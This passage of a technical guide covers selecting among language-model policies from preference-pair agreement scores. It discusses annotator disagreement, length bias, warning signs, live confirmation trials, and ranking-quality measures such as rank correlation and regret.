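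Filtering makes a ranking more stable, but it also removes the pairs on which people disagree, and those disagreements mostly aren't mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as the preferred level of detail or an ambiguous prompt influenced over 75% of them. It's better to keep the individual votes and report accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed pairs. Removing a few careless annotators may not help much, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that inconsistency varies smoothly across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones.

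High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out a shared bias, which is the harmful kind of error. Two annotators who both favour long responses, whether people or language models, will agree more often for that reason. In *TaP*, model annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but that alone doesn't mean their labels are more accurate than human ones.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
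|---|---|---|
| Raw and length-normalised rankings disagree | Response length affects the order | Use only pairs of equal length |
| A candidate is much more accurate when the longer response won | The candidate favours length | Have experts grade a sample for content |
| Accuracy is above the ceiling set by label noise | The candidate trained on the pairs or shares the annotators' biases | Collect new pairs |
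| The order changes with $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\lambda$ | A few large margins dominate | Count correct pairs instead |
| Both recorded responses have become much less probable | Probability has moved to other responses | Read samples from the policy |
| The lead disappears without one annotator or group of prompts | The pairs are not independent | Compute clustered errors |
| Importance weights average far from 1 | The logging policy rarely behaves like the candidate | Judge new outputs |

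The first check works because dividing by length can't change the order of two equally long responses, so the raw and normalised comparisons always agree on those pairs. If A also leads on them, its lead doesn't depend on how the score treats length, although there may be few such pairs to judge from.

### Confirming the leaders

A high agreement score doesn't guarantee good behaviour, so the last step is to compare what the leading candidates produce. The most direct way is to give two of them the same new prompts and ask people which response is better. With 1,000 independent judgements, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

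The order in which people see the responses should be random. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so position had little overall effect. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes another useful check, which is to compare two samples from the same model and confirm that neither wins reliably.

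Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, just to reduce noise. This changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. Sampling several answers per prompt is safer. New judges may share the old judges' biases, so a medical chatbot, for example, needs a separate safety assessment even if people prefer its answers.

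Research on robots and games offers a way to spread a small number of live trials over many candidates. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, start with an estimate of each policy's return from recorded data. If $\rho$ is this estimate, $\sigma_\rho$ its typical error, $\bar r$ the average result of $N$ live trials and $\sigma_r$ the noise in one trial, the two sources combine into

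$$\frac{\rho/\sigma_\rho^2 + N\bar r/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_\rho^2 + N/\sigma_r^2}$$

Suppose old data suggest a win rate of 60% with a typical error of 5 points, and the policy wins 50 of 100 new comparisons. The new result also has a standard error of 5 points, so the combined estimate is 55%.

Their method also assumes that policies with similar actions have similar returns. It measures similarity by the average distance between two policies' actions in recorded states, much like DPPO's policy-segment distance. A trial of one policy therefore also updates the estimates for similar ones. The method next tries the policy with the highest sum of estimated return and an uncertainty bonus, so that promising but little-tested policies are also tried.

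In simulated manipulation tasks with 200 candidate policies, running fewer than 100 trials more than halved the gap between the chosen policy and the best one, compared with choosing from recorded data alone. On a real robot that stacked objects, ranking the policies from recorded data already worked very well, but the method still did better within 200 trials. Poor initial estimates made the method perform worse, and ignoring them sometimes worked better.

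The initial estimates in these experiments came from recorded rewards and were in the same units as the live results, but agreement scores are not. A ranking accuracy of 72% doesn't mean the policy will have a win rate of 72%, so a developer would first have to learn how accuracy relates to win rate from earlier policies whose win rates are known.

### Measuring the quality of a ranking

Win rates of earlier policies also show whether a score would have ranked them well. As *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, a score used for selection doesn't have to match true performance, only to correlate well with it. Bhargava and colleagues use the share of policy pairs in the wrong order. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses Spearman's rank correlation, which for $K$ policies without ties is

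$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s true and estimated ranks. The same paper uses regret at $k$, the gap between the best policy overall and the best among the top $k$ in the ranking.

The example below has five policies, numbered from best to worst, with true win rates of 64%, 62%, 58%, 45% and 28%.

| Estimated order | Policy pairs in the wrong order | Rank correlation | Regret, top choice | Regret, top two |
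|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 60% | 0.0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 20% | 0.7 | 6 points | 0 points |
| 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 | 20% | 0.7 | 2 points | 2 points |

The first ranking correctly identifies the best policy but is otherwise useless. The second and third have the same rank correlation, but the third is better for someone who will deploy the top choice untested, and the second is better for someone who can test two policies. A single such result is weak evidence, though, because a random order of five policies has a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

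Zhang and Jiang divide regret by the gap between the best and the worst candidate, so that results from different tasks are comparable. The top choice in the second ranking then has a regret of 6/36, or 0.17.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, argue that the best way to rank policies depends on which of these measures matters. They estimate a probability distribution over the policies' true values, draw many possible sets of values from it, and pick the ranking with the best average result on the chosen measure. Ranking by a cautious lower estimate of each value, which is common where safety matters, did not always reduce regret.

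An evaluator can repeatedly resample the prompts and recompute the ranking from the agreement scores. If one candidate comes first in 55% of the resamples and another in 40%, both are worth testing with fresh comparisons. Resampling measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of prompts. It can't detect a bias that all the labels share, or show how far agreement differs from behaviour.

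Developers without earlier policies to learn from can test a selection method in simulation. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) sets up such tests with a known environment, a behaviour policy that generates the recorded data, and a list of policies to evaluate. For agreement scores, the simulation would also need artificial judges, which should have systematic biases as well as random errors. A score that works when the errors are only random can still pick the wrong policy when the judges favour long responses.
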